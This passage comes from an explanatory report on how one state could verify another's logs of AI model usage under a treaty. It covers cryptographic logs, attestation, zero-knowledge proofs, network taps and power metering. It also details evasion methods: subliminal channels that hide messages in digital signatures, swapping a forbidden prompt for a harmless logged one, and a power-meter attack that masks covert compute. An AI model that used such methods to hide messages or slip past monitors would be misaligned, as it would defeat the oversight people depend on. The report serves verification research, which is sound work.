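If no single custodian seems safe, each participant can have its own copy. The international network that monitors for nuclear tests works roughly this way, with more than 300 stations that detect shock waves, sound and radioactive particles. Each country operates the stations on its own territory and sends the data to a center in Vienna run by the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The center analyzes the data and shares it with all the treaty's signatories. They fear hidden tests by one another, but once the data has been shared, a host country can no longer change every copy.

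But a country that hosts monitoring stations can stop sending their data. On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test site near Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, killed five employees of the state nuclear company. According to The Fiji Times, the two nearest Russian monitoring stations for radioactive particles, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on August 10. The head of the CTBTO published a simulation in which the plume reached them on August 10 and 11. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reported that only two of Russia's seven such stations were transmitting by August 13.

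Russia told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Michael Schöppner, a scientist who works closely with the organization, told DW that the pattern could indicate a deliberate shutdown, because the silent stations were those downwind of the site. No one has publicly established the cause. Two stations came back by August 20 and began sending the missing data, according to TASS. The same day, Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, called transmission "strictly voluntary for any country". His claim had some legal basis, since the treaty has never entered into force.

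The network made the silence public within days, and a log custodian could do the same by publishing an hourly count of the entries it receives. The stations also sign their data electronically, which makes a later forgery harder to pass off but does not stop anyone from withholding data.

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, told Dawn that the network monitoring nuclear explosions was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data (*Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast*, 2019). Shock waves and particles cross borders, and other countries' stations pick them up. An AI request sent from an office in country A to a data center in the same country leaves nothing for a sensor in country B to detect, so B could not fill a gap in A's log from its own measurements. A would not send readable prompts to every member of a treaty, but it might agree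 to circulate totals, or encrypted entries with a trustee holding the key.

### What happens before the deposit

Even a careful custodian can protect a record only after it is deposited. The investigation of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shows the value and the limits of that protection.

Iran's armed forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran on January 8, 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Under international aviation rules, the country where a crash happens leads the safety investigation, so Iran led the investigation into its own military's act. It also had the two flight recorders, which contained the cockpit sound and the flight data. Ukraine, Canada and other countries that had lost citizens feared a cover-up. Transport Canada's *Background Overview of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* describes how Canada pressed Iran for months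 to have the recorders read, which the rules required "without delay".

Iran eventually asked France's air accident bureau to read the flight recorders, ending what FlightGlobal called nearly six months of political impasse. The readout began in Paris on July 20 with investigators from the affected states present, and they recovered the data within the week, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB confirms completion of download and preliminary analysis of recorders* (2020). When Iran published a summary in August, the board found it consistent with what its investigators had learned in Paris (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, *TSB confirms receipt of the flight recorder readout report*, 2020).

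A neutral laboratory, with many foreign witnesses present, produced an account of the recordings that even a hostile government could accept. Access was still unequal, because Canada never obtained the status that would have let its two investigators listen to the cockpit recording or use the flight data directly.

The recorders could not show why an Iranian unit had fired. According to Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Iran blamed a misaligned radar and an operator who fired without permission. They found this plausible but noted that Iran had provided no evidence for it. Iran's investigators said military activities were outside their remit, so no neutral examiner reviewed the missile unit's training, calibration or communications. Other evidence was already gone. A later Canadian forensic report found that Iran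 had bulldozed the crash site, according to CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned*.

A usage log is harder to trust than those recorders because A's provider decides what it captures. An airliner's recorders start running before takeoff, and nobody in Tehran chose what they recorded. If the provider leaves out certain customers' requests, the custodian will faithfully preserve an incomplete log.

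Custody would therefore help much more with breaches that A's government discovers afterward than with those it plans itself. Suppose a criminal gang in A uses the provider's model to attack B's power grid, and A's government is embarrassed and wants to delete the log entries. If the provider deposits its logs with the custodian every hour, the government would almost certainly learn of the attack too late to remove them. But if A's own intelligence service plans the attack, it knows in advance which accounts it will use and can have the provider keep their requests out of the log from the start. More frequent deposits would not help B in that case. B would need evidence, from something A did not control, that the provider's software had logged every request.

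## The case for cryptographic proof that a log is authentic

If A's provider could prove mathematically that nobody had changed the log since a certain hour, B would not have to trust whoever stored it. Supporters of cryptographic logs propose that the provider publish a short number, computed from the log, soon after the entries are recorded. The number would reveal nothing about the prompts, but B could use it years later to detect whether even a single letter had changed. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where rivals faced a very similar problem half a century ago.

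### Sensors on a rival's test site

From about 1970, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on sensors that one state could bury at another's test site to detect banned explosions. The inspecting state feared that the host would replace the seismic data with a recording from a quiet day, and the host feared that the sensor would transmit more than seismic data.

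In *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a 2020 textbook, the security engineer Ross Anderson describes a design that put the seismometer in a steel tube, in a drill hole filled with concrete, so anyone digging toward it would probably shake it and be detected. The sensor added a digital signature to its data. The signature was a number computed with a secret key, and anyone could check it with the matching public key. The sensor package generated the secret key only after both sides had sealed the package. Otherwise a state caught cheating could have said that the official who held the key had defected and forged the evidence.

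The host also needed to read everything the sensor sent. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that the host received a key that could decrypt messages but not create them. The host could check that each message contained only the expected readings before passing it on.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, saw how a sensor could defeat this check. Suppose the sensor has two secret encryption keys, and a reading encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text. The host finds nothing wrong, but the inspecting state, which knows both keys, can tell which one the sensor used and read that choice as a 0 or a 1. Simmons called this the subliminal channel.

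In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them, as Simmons recalled in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998). Trucks would shuffle 100 missiles around the field, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would send Moscow one signed answer saying whether it held a missile. Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos (2^10 = 1,024), so sensors rigged to hide that many bits in their answers could have revealed which silos to target. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the National Security Agency thought the leak would be easy to prevent in practice, and that the scheme was dropped because of its high cost. A reader of the blog doubted that the missiles were Minutemen.

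Digital signatures can hide much longer messages. In a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, the signer keeps a number u secret and publishes a prime p, a base w and the value of w^u (mod p). To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, computes x = w^r (mod p), and finds the y that satisfies m = ux + ry (mod p − 1). The signature is x and y. A cheating signer uses the hidden message as r. Everyone else sees a valid signature, but an accomplice who knows u can solve the equation for r. With toy values of p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, signing the message 9 with r = 3 gives x = 10 and y = 9. The accomplice recovers the 3 by computing (9 − 7 × 10) ÷ 9 (mod 22).

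A rigged sensor can still hide messages in its signatures even if the key is generated inside the sealed package. It can try random numbers until agreed bits of the signature match the message, which takes about 1,000 tries for ten bits. An accomplice can read those bits without any secret key. Anderson recommends a scheme such as deterministic RSA, in which the signer does not choose a random number.

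In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposed a form of shared signing that links authentication channels contributed by the different participants. Each participant would need to trust only its own part, and nobody could forge data undetected unless all of them colluded. Simmons declared that "a complete technical solution is in hand", but he had assumed that a working sensor already existed and that cheating could occur only in the handling of its data. That assumption fails for a usage log, because A's provider runs the software that does the sensing.

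States have since adopted versions of shared control. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes an unnamed international organization that began building such a system in 1999 to monitor environmental contaminants. Its stations signed data as close to the sensor as possible, and several people had to approve each station's key. Some member states preferred the US government's Digital Signature Standard to RSA because they worried about exporting encryption technology. That standard uses a random number for each signature, which leaves room for a subliminal channel. All members could see the data, so there was little to send secretly through that channel, but the temptation to leak AI prompts this way would be much stronger.

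Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication at all critical nuclear test monitoring stations. The network still depends on people to manage the keys. In April 2026, the CTBTO offered a course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, on generating keys and installing certificates.

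### From 10 million records to 32 bytes

A modern usage log would carry signatures, but its main protection would be a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. Changing one comma in a prompt gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. A provider that publishes the hash can therefore keep the record secret, but it cannot later produce a different record that matches it.

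Predictable records need extra protection. If a record held only an account number, a time and the word "yes", B could hash every likely combination and look for a match. The provider would therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveal that number only when it opened the record.

Publishing 10 million separate hashes would take 320 megabytes a month. A Merkle tree reduces them to one hash, called the root. Suppose a log has eight records. The provider hashes each record to get H1 to H8, then joins neighboring hashes and hashes each pair to get H12, H34, H56 and H78. It combines those in the same way into H1234 and H5678, then hashes these two together to get the root. If anyone changes a record, the root changes too.

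To prove that record 3 is in the log, the provider sends B the record with H4, H12 and H5678. B hashes the record, combines the result with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678. If the final hash matches the root published in January, the record was in January's log in exactly this form. The proof takes three hashes, or 96 bytes.

Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. A tree can hold about 8.4 million records with 23 hashes per proof and about 16.8 million with 24, so a tree of 10 million records needs at most 24 hashes per proof, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

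B would then have far less to collect. If A's provider published a root every hour, B would receive 720 roots in a 30-day month, about 23 kilobytes, while the 80 gigabytes of text stayed in A. B could choose 10,000 entries at random and have the provider open them for inspectors in a closed room. The proofs for those entries would total less than 8 megabytes. If the provider had altered an entry after publishing its root, the proof would fail. If it had destroyed the entry or refused to open it, B would know which one was missing.

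As with a custodian's copy, the protection starts only at publication, so the provider could still change anything it liked during the preceding hour.

### One log for every reader

B also has to know that February's log still contains everything that was in January's. If January's log has six records, its root combines H1234 with H56. After records 7 and 8 arrive in February, H56 joins H78 to form H5678, and the new root combines H1234 with that. To prove that the old records are still there, the provider sends B the hashes H1234, H56 and H78. B rebuilds the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If both match the published roots, the first six records are unchanged and in the same order. For a log of 10 million records, such a proof needs only about two dozen hashes.

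But a dishonest provider could keep two logs, each consistent with its own earlier versions. A customer in a third country might confirm that the first log included its request, while B was reading the second log, which omitted it.

Outside witnesses can prevent a log's operator from showing different versions to different readers. A witness remembers the last root it saw and signs a new one only if the new tree extends the old. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, two conflicting roots need six signatures, so one dishonest witness that signs both is enough to get both accepted. If readers require four signatures, the two roots need eight, and three witnesses must cheat. The stricter rule makes the log easier to stop, because any two witnesses can block new roots by refusing to sign. The two rival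 states could each appoint one witness and choose the other three together, so neither could halt the log alone.

Witnesses need only hashes, so they would be much less tempting targets for hackers than a custodian that holds prompts.

If B's witness were a sealed device in A's data center, it could hide data in its signatures, which is the problem Simmons described. He estimated in 1998 that a signature made with the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits. A device that read and signed all 10 million entries could therefore leak about 250 megabytes a month. If it signed only the hourly roots, the limit would be about 18 kilobytes a month, and if it received only hashes, it would have very little useful information to leak.

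### Certificate Transparency

The best-known working system of this kind protects web browsing. A browser relies on certificate authorities, organizations that vouch for the link between a website's name and its cryptographic key. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public append-only logs built as Merkle trees. Since 2018 Chrome has required each new public certificate to come with signed promises from log operators to record it.

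The logs have exposed misconduct. In 2015 Google found that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec said they were for internal testing. After further problems, the major browsers stopped trusting its certificates.

An accidental error can look like tampering. In 2021 a log run by DigiCert no longer matched its published root because of a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware fault, and DigiCert had to stop adding certificates to it. Web browsers could use other logs, but in a treaty between A and B the same fault could lead to an accusation of cheating. The two states would therefore need an agreed way to investigate such faults, and preferably a second copy of each record.

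Certificate Transparency also has a means of enforcement that an AI log would lack. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, which makes them nearly useless, but an unlogged AI answer is as useful as a logged one. Honest customers could install software that refused answers without a log receipt, but an intelligence service that wanted to hide its requests would not install it.

These techniques are ready to use, which is a strong argument for starting with them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists cryptographic audit trails among the first steps states could take while more sophisticated checks built into chips are still a few years away.

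### Attesting the software that writes the log

A Merkle tree protects a false entry as well as a true one. The provider needs evidence from the computation itself to show that an entry describes a real run of the stated model. Attestation gets this evidence from the chip. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. As the system starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software, from the lowest-level firmware up to the AI program. An inspector sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns it with the hashes, signed with a built-in key. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old answer. The inspector checks that the manufacturer has certified the key and compares the hashes with those of software both states have examined.

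In the example, the approved program would confirm that the model's weights matched a published hash and write a log entry before it released any output. A's provider could no longer swap in a weaker model or rewrite a prompt without defeating the chip's security. In 2024, Phala Network, which sells this kind of computing, found that it slowed most typical requests on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7%.

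Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using protected execution to confirm that a model under evaluation is the one in deployment. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The method also requires trust in the chip manufacturer, which one side may distrust.

Apple already uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the service it launched in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for its phones. Apple publishes the hashes of the server software in an append-only log, and a phone sends a request only to a server that can attest to running a listed version. This lets Apple show that the servers do not keep prompts after answering. Although customers would find it much less attractive, a provider could use the same tools to show that a server logs every prompt it receives.

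*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) applies similar ideas to billing. The provider signs a receipt for each use, and either attestation or a mathematical proof ties the number of tokens billed to a real run. The signature alone would not be enough because, as Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next*, a signed receipt comes from "the party whose cheating we want to detect".

### Running the request again

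B's inspectors could also test a logged request by running it again, a method called recomputation. But the rerun often gives a different answer even when the log is accurate. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition can depend on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. In one test cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, although it was set to choose its highest-scoring token every time.

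Karvonen and colleagues found a way to tolerate these differences. An AI model gives each possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and chooses the token with the highest total. It generates the noise from a number called the seed, so if the provider records the seed, an inspector can recreate the noise exactly. Over 98% of the recorded tokens then match the inspector's. For the rest, the inspector measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total. A small gap is probably a rounding difference, while repeated large gaps suggest a different model or altered settings. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with averages from honest runs.

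The researchers tested this on models compressed to 4 bits per weight, a common way to save money. With 300 tokens of output, the method separated compressed from honest runs with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a random compressed batch looked more suspicious than a random honest one over 99.9% of the time. When honest runs came from two types of Nvidia chip, the researchers had more trouble detecting a small change in a setting that controls randomness. A and B could reduce this problem by agreeing on the hardware and on software that always adds numbers in the same order.

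A second version of the method compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values and can detect 4-bit compression from only two tokens. But matching fingerprints don't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write an output by hand, run the model over it, and record genuine fingerprints.

Rechecking takes fairly little computing time because the inspector can feed the finished text through the model all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it. Access is the larger difficulty, because the inspector needs the prompt, the seed and the model's weights, which A would be extremely reluctant to give B. The two states could run the checks in a data center they both trusted, but Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order".

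Even if the match were perfect, A could easily have forged the log. Suppose A's provider wants to hide a prompt about a substation's control network. It can write a prompt about a school timetable, run the real model on that, and log the second request in place of the first. This would take only one extra request, and B could not detect it by recomputing the output.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model run

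A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The provider would use one to prove that a model matching a published commitment produced a given output from a given prompt. To do this, the provider converts the model's calculations into equations over whole numbers and commits to the values at every step. Random challenges then combine the equations into a much smaller set that a verifier can check quickly. If the provider has cheated at any step covered by the proof, the check almost certainly fails.

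These proofs became much more practical in 2026. In late 2025 Karvonen and colleagues called them impractical, citing an estimate that proving a 2,000-token output from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. A year later, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proving a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Part of the improvement comes from using one proof for the whole sequence, whereas the earlier estimate assumed a separate proof for each token.

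Anthropic's FlashProve handles a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and keeps the weights secret. Solberg reports that it proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip, in batches of 24. The core protocol has computer-checked security proofs. By default, however, each FlashProve proof checks only one output token. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can support the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.

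Other systems save time by checking random parts of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that puts the model's internal values in a Merkle tree and opens a few paths through them. Committing to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof with an older system. However, the openings reveal some of the model's values and weights. Song, an independent researcher, combines random checks with secrecy.

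| System | Model tested | Time reported | Proof size | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg's Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | Not zero-knowledge; repeated proofs could leak secret weights |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters, of which 16.15 billion are active for each token | 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same text normally, according to Song | About 18.8 MB per request | Covers 1,024-token windows and does not check random sampling |
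| Song's FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters | 450.2 seconds of GPU time | 8 MiB | Default settings tolerate errors in just under half the computation |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion parameters | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run | About 3.4 MB | Reveals some internal values and weights |

Full proofs like Sable's require the provider to serve a whole-number version of its model. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which produces the rounding differences described above. Solberg's version of the 32-billion-parameter model had the same top choice of token as the original at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, a 100-token answer from the original would almost never match the proof, so the provider could not add proofs to its existing service without changing the answers customers receive. The change might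 be acceptable, since Solberg's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

Song avoids this requirement by leaving the normal service unchanged and allowing for rounding errors in each sampled calculation. The system produced no false alarms in tests on about 3.8 million blocks and rows of calculations. Its tolerance is designed to catch a company running a cheaper model to save money. Reducing the tolerated share of bad computation from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, with a similar increase in the work of proving.

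Proving every entry in A's log would take too much storage. Solberg's smallest reported proof is 106 MiB, so 10 million of them would fill more than a petabyte, over 10,000 times the size of the log. B can test a random sample instead, because the Merkle tree commits the provider to every entry before B chooses which ones to test. At 6.4 cents each, proofs for 10,000 entries would cost about $640 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Proofs for the most capable commercial models would probably cost much more.

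These are research systems and early products. Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Meta's model, not on its own model, Claude. The startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Its early results came from a single H100 chip, and its system could process about 16,000 tokens at a time.

Like recomputation, a zero-knowledge proof does not expose an invented request. Song acknowledges that such a proof shows only that the provider has a valid run of the model. If A's provider ran the model on the school timetable, it could prove that run.

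Zero-knowledge proofs could be more useful for checking the subject of a prompt without revealing the text. A and B could agree on a classifier, a small AI model that labels prompts as forbidden or allowed. A's provider would then prove that the classifier had labeled a committed prompt as allowed, without showing B the prompt. But A would know the classifier and could rework a forbidden prompt until it passed.

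### What the tools can and cannot prove

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) distinguishes between checking declared uses of AI chips and ruling out undeclared ones. The tools above help with declared uses, but none can show that every request was logged. The methods the paper surveys for finding undeclared use are meant to detect thousands of chips running for months, not 100 stray requests.

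The tools also do not identify the person behind an account. A request from a front company produces a valid hash and a valid proof no matter who is paying.

| Tool | Authenticity | Completeness | Correct user and model | Protection of secrets | Continued access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree with published roots | Yes, once the root is published | No; exposes only later deletions | No | Yes, until the provider opens an entry | No; the provider can refuse to open entries |
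| Outside witnesses | Help by keeping all readers on the same log | No | No | Yes, if they receive only hashes | No, but they can make an interruption public |
| Attestation | Yes, while the approved program creates the entry, if the chip is secure | Only for requests to attested machines | Model, yes; user, no | Yes, if the chip is secure | No |
| Recomputation | Partly; detects outputs that do not fit the logged prompt | No | Model, with a small chance of error; user, no | Only in a data center both states trust | No; inspectors need the weights and old prompts |
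| Zero-knowledge proof | Partly; cannot detect an invented request that the model really processed | No | Model, yes; user, no | Yes, if the proof hides both the weights and the prompt | No; the provider must agree to produce the proof |

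## The case for measuring usage independently of the provider

B cannot use cryptography to detect a request that A's provider never logged. Most researchers who work on verifying AI treaties therefore treat the provider's log as A's declaration of its own conduct, which B still has to check. They want B to measure something the provider does not control, such as the traffic on its cables or the electricity its chips use, and see whether the logged requests account for all of it.

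### Lessons from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors then count, weigh and sample it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The chemistry of samples taken by inspectors at the plant pointed to several operations over about three years. This showed that the declaration was incomplete, though nobody could say how much plutonium was missing. North Korea refused the inspectors access to two suspected waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

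Iraq exposed a different weakness in nuclear inspections, which until 1991 were largely confined to declared material. Iraq carried out part of a secret weapons program at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors visited regularly. In 1997 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

Baker and colleagues adapted the agency's approach to AI. In their framework, B has to confirm that the computing A declares took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that A's known data centers did nothing else, and that A has no hidden data centers. A state that wants to cheat will target the weakest of these four checks. The 100 forbidden requests, once removed from the log, are undeclared work in a known data center.

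The framework has six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. It is meant for very large projects. According to the paper, chip security features and network taps might also work for small-scale use, but the other four layers probably wouldn't.

| Layer | How it works | Could it reveal 100 missing requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Possibly, if every chip is secure |
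| Network taps | Separate devices sample or fingerprint the data passing between machines | Possibly, if no traffic avoids the taps |
| Analog sensors | Meters outside the chips record power, heat or electromagnetic signals | Very unlikely, because measurement error would be far larger |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations to inspectors in confidence | Only if one of the few people involved came forward |
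| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Only if they questioned one of the few people involved |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other, as it does already | Only with a well-placed source or intercept |

### Tapping the cables

A network tap resembles the factory inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and could X-ray containers large enough to hold a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The inspectors didn't have to trust the factory's production records, because they saw what came out of the gate.

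The most detailed plan for doing this with AI is a working draft by Cankaya (2026), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. A's provider would group its AI servers into pods of perhaps a few hundred chips, connected to the outside world only through monitored cables. On each cable, a splitter made of fused glass fiber would send a copy of the signal to B's tap. The tap would hash the data in slices, without interpreting it, and send out only the hashes.

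A would check every hash the tap sent by recomputing it from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap was sending nothing else. A's equipment would then retransmit the hashes, in case B's device had hidden a message in their timing or in the optical signal. B would have hashes of everything that crossed the boundary, while the readable text stayed in A. The design is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter".

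A's provider would also supply a manifest listing what each run of hashes contained, such as a prompt, an answer or a file download. This makes it much harder to omit a request from the log, because B still holds a hash of the data that crossed the cable. The provider would have to pass that data off as something else. The tap would also expose a harmless prompt logged in place of the real one, because the real prompt would have left its own hash.

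To test the manifest, B picks hashes at random. The provider brings the matching data into a sealed room in the data center. There, separate computers trusted by A, B and a third party rebuild the data, compare it with the hash and the manifest, rerun the request, and screen it for forbidden uses. The computers must all agree before any result leaves the room. If they find nothing wrong, B learns little more than which hashes passed.

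The position of a tap determines how much data it has to store. According to Baker and colleagues, the links between AI chips can carry about a terabyte a second, and those between servers about a tenth of that. A tap that stored all of this would fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds. Prompts and answers take up far less space, so Cankaya puts the taps on each pod's outside connection. They would also pick up file transfers, maintenance sessions and other traffic there, and he lists the actual mix as an open research question. If the traffic is still encrypted when it reaches the tap, the provider would have to keep the keys so that it could be read later in the sealed room.

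A could also try to get requests past the tap with an unrecorded cable or a radio link, so the plan depends as much on guards, inspections and sensors around the building as on the taps. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that focuses on the data leaving the data center. Inspectors test how well a permitted computation predicts each sampled output. The better the prediction, the less the output can carry of the results of hidden work. A's intelligence service might still run a forbidden request inside the data center, but it would have trouble getting the answer out.

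### How many requests B would have to check

B can find gaps in the log only by sampling traffic that it captured independently.

Suppose B's taps capture all 10 million requests in a month, and the log omits 0.1% of them. If B checks 3,000 of the requests at random against the log, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%. That chance falls quickly as the missing share shrinks.

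| Share missing from the log | Requests missing out of 10 million | Chance that 3,000 random checks reveal a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.3% | about 2.6 million |

Three thousand checks would therefore expose a provider that routinely hid a group of customers, but would probably miss the 100 requests about the power grid. The sealed room could run far more checks if the work were fully automated, though 300,000 a month would mean rebuilding and rerunning a request about every nine seconds.

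Repeated checks help B if A keeps cheating. If A hid 100 requests and B made 3,000 checks every month, B would have about an even chance of finding at least one hidden request within two years. Cankaya argues that the chance of detection does not have to be high, because a state will hold back from cheating if the expected harm from exposure exceeds the gain. That is plausible for a long-running violation in peacetime, but a state preparing a single attack just before a war might readily accept a 3% risk of detection.

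A request could also be missing because of an innocent fault, like the flipped bit in DigiCert's log. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and to agree on stages of investigation that end in a finding of error or malice. His draft leaves the details open.

Instead of using a tap, B could much more cheaply send requests from ordinary-looking accounts and check whether they appear in the log. This would catch sloppy logging, but it would not reveal whether A was hiding its own intelligence service's requests, because B cannot send those. Baker and colleagues see a similar limit in testing public AI services, since the tests miss non-public use and a dishonest provider might recognize the tester.

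### Accounting for the chips

B could use compute accounting, which checks whether the log explains all the work the chips did, instead of following individual requests. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates the computing a cloud customer uses by multiplying the chip's peak speed, its utilization (the fraction of peak speed it actually achieves), the number of active seconds, and the number of chips.

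Suppose a data center in A has 10,000 chips and B's meters show that all of them were active throughout the month. B uses the formula to estimate how much computing the chips should have done. The logged requests account for 92% of that estimate, which leaves the work of 800 chips unexplained.

That could conceal a lot of use. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion operations for each token, so an Nvidia H100 chip running at 30% of its peak speed takes about a second to process a 2,000-token request. In a month, 800 such chips could answer about two billion requests, 200 times the number logged by the provider in the example. One chip could answer the 100 forbidden requests in less than two minutes.

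The missing 8% could also have an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues note that utilization varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the engineers' skill. If B assumed 40% utilization and the provider achieved 36.8%, an honest log would account for 92% of the expected work.

The same uncertainty can help a provider cheat. If the provider secretly reached 43.5% utilization, it could do all its declared work on 9,200 chips and use the other 800 for undeclared work, while the log would appear to account for all 10,000. B could protect itself by assuming a very high utilization, but then honest providers would keep failing the test. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors give providers technical help to reach the assumed level, which A might welcome.

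### What a power meter can show

Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter seems to offer a more direct measurement. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They assumed the best case for this method, in which the meter was perfectly accurate and the declared work had really run.

The main problem was that the energy used per operation is not fixed. On the A100, it varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format, and by a factor of almost two with the values being multiplied. An operator could therefore do its declared work in the most energy-efficient way, use the energy it saved for hidden work, and still produce an ordinary meter reading.

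With a meter and a check on the declared number format, the researchers could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work can use a simpler format in which the chip runs twice as fast. This theoretical ceiling may be unreachable in practice, but the researchers built a working attack that hid work equal to 41% of capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

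Further checks and assumptions lowered the ceiling to 5.9%. B would have to rerun the declared work on its own hardware and observe the chip's clock speed, which no available method can do reliably enough. B would also have to assume that the hidden work used as much energy as the language-model computing in the experiment, and that the chip never dropped to its lowest idle power. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the result to whole data centers. If it applied there, 5.9% of 10,000 chips would be 590, so even under these conditions the meter could miss most of the 800-chip gap.

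A meter also cannot show B what the chips were working on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. Such readings would reveal even less about whether a prompt concerned a power grid.

### Checking the declared work

Compute accounting has another loophole. If 800 chips are unexplained, A's provider can invent enough requests to explain them. To find out whether the logged requests took place, B has to rerun a sample of them, which requires a secure place to work and the original prompts.

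Baker and colleagues propose checking the sample in a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to protect. B would supply, guard and operate the machines so that A could not rig the results. A would control the room around them, block radio signals, supervise the operators and search them as they left, so that B would learn little more than whether the sample complied.

Keeping the prompts is harder because some business customers' contracts forbid it. Baker and colleagues offer several compromises, most of which would have drawbacks for B.

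- Customers with little data could be exempt and simply vouch for their own use. An intelligence service could then spread its requests over many small accounts, so inspectors would need to check the identities of a sample of customers.
- Large customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request. This would suit a bank, but A's intelligence service would be keeping the evidence against itself.
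- The provider could delete the text after a few days if nothing looked wrong, in which case B could not go back in June to what happened in January.
- B could choose a random sample from the hashes without seeing the text, and the provider would keep only those prompts. Customers would lose much less privacy, but B could not later look up a particular account.

Any of these could also include encryption and storage in the customer's own country. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the text adds around 0.01% to the cost of running a large model.

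### What employees could add

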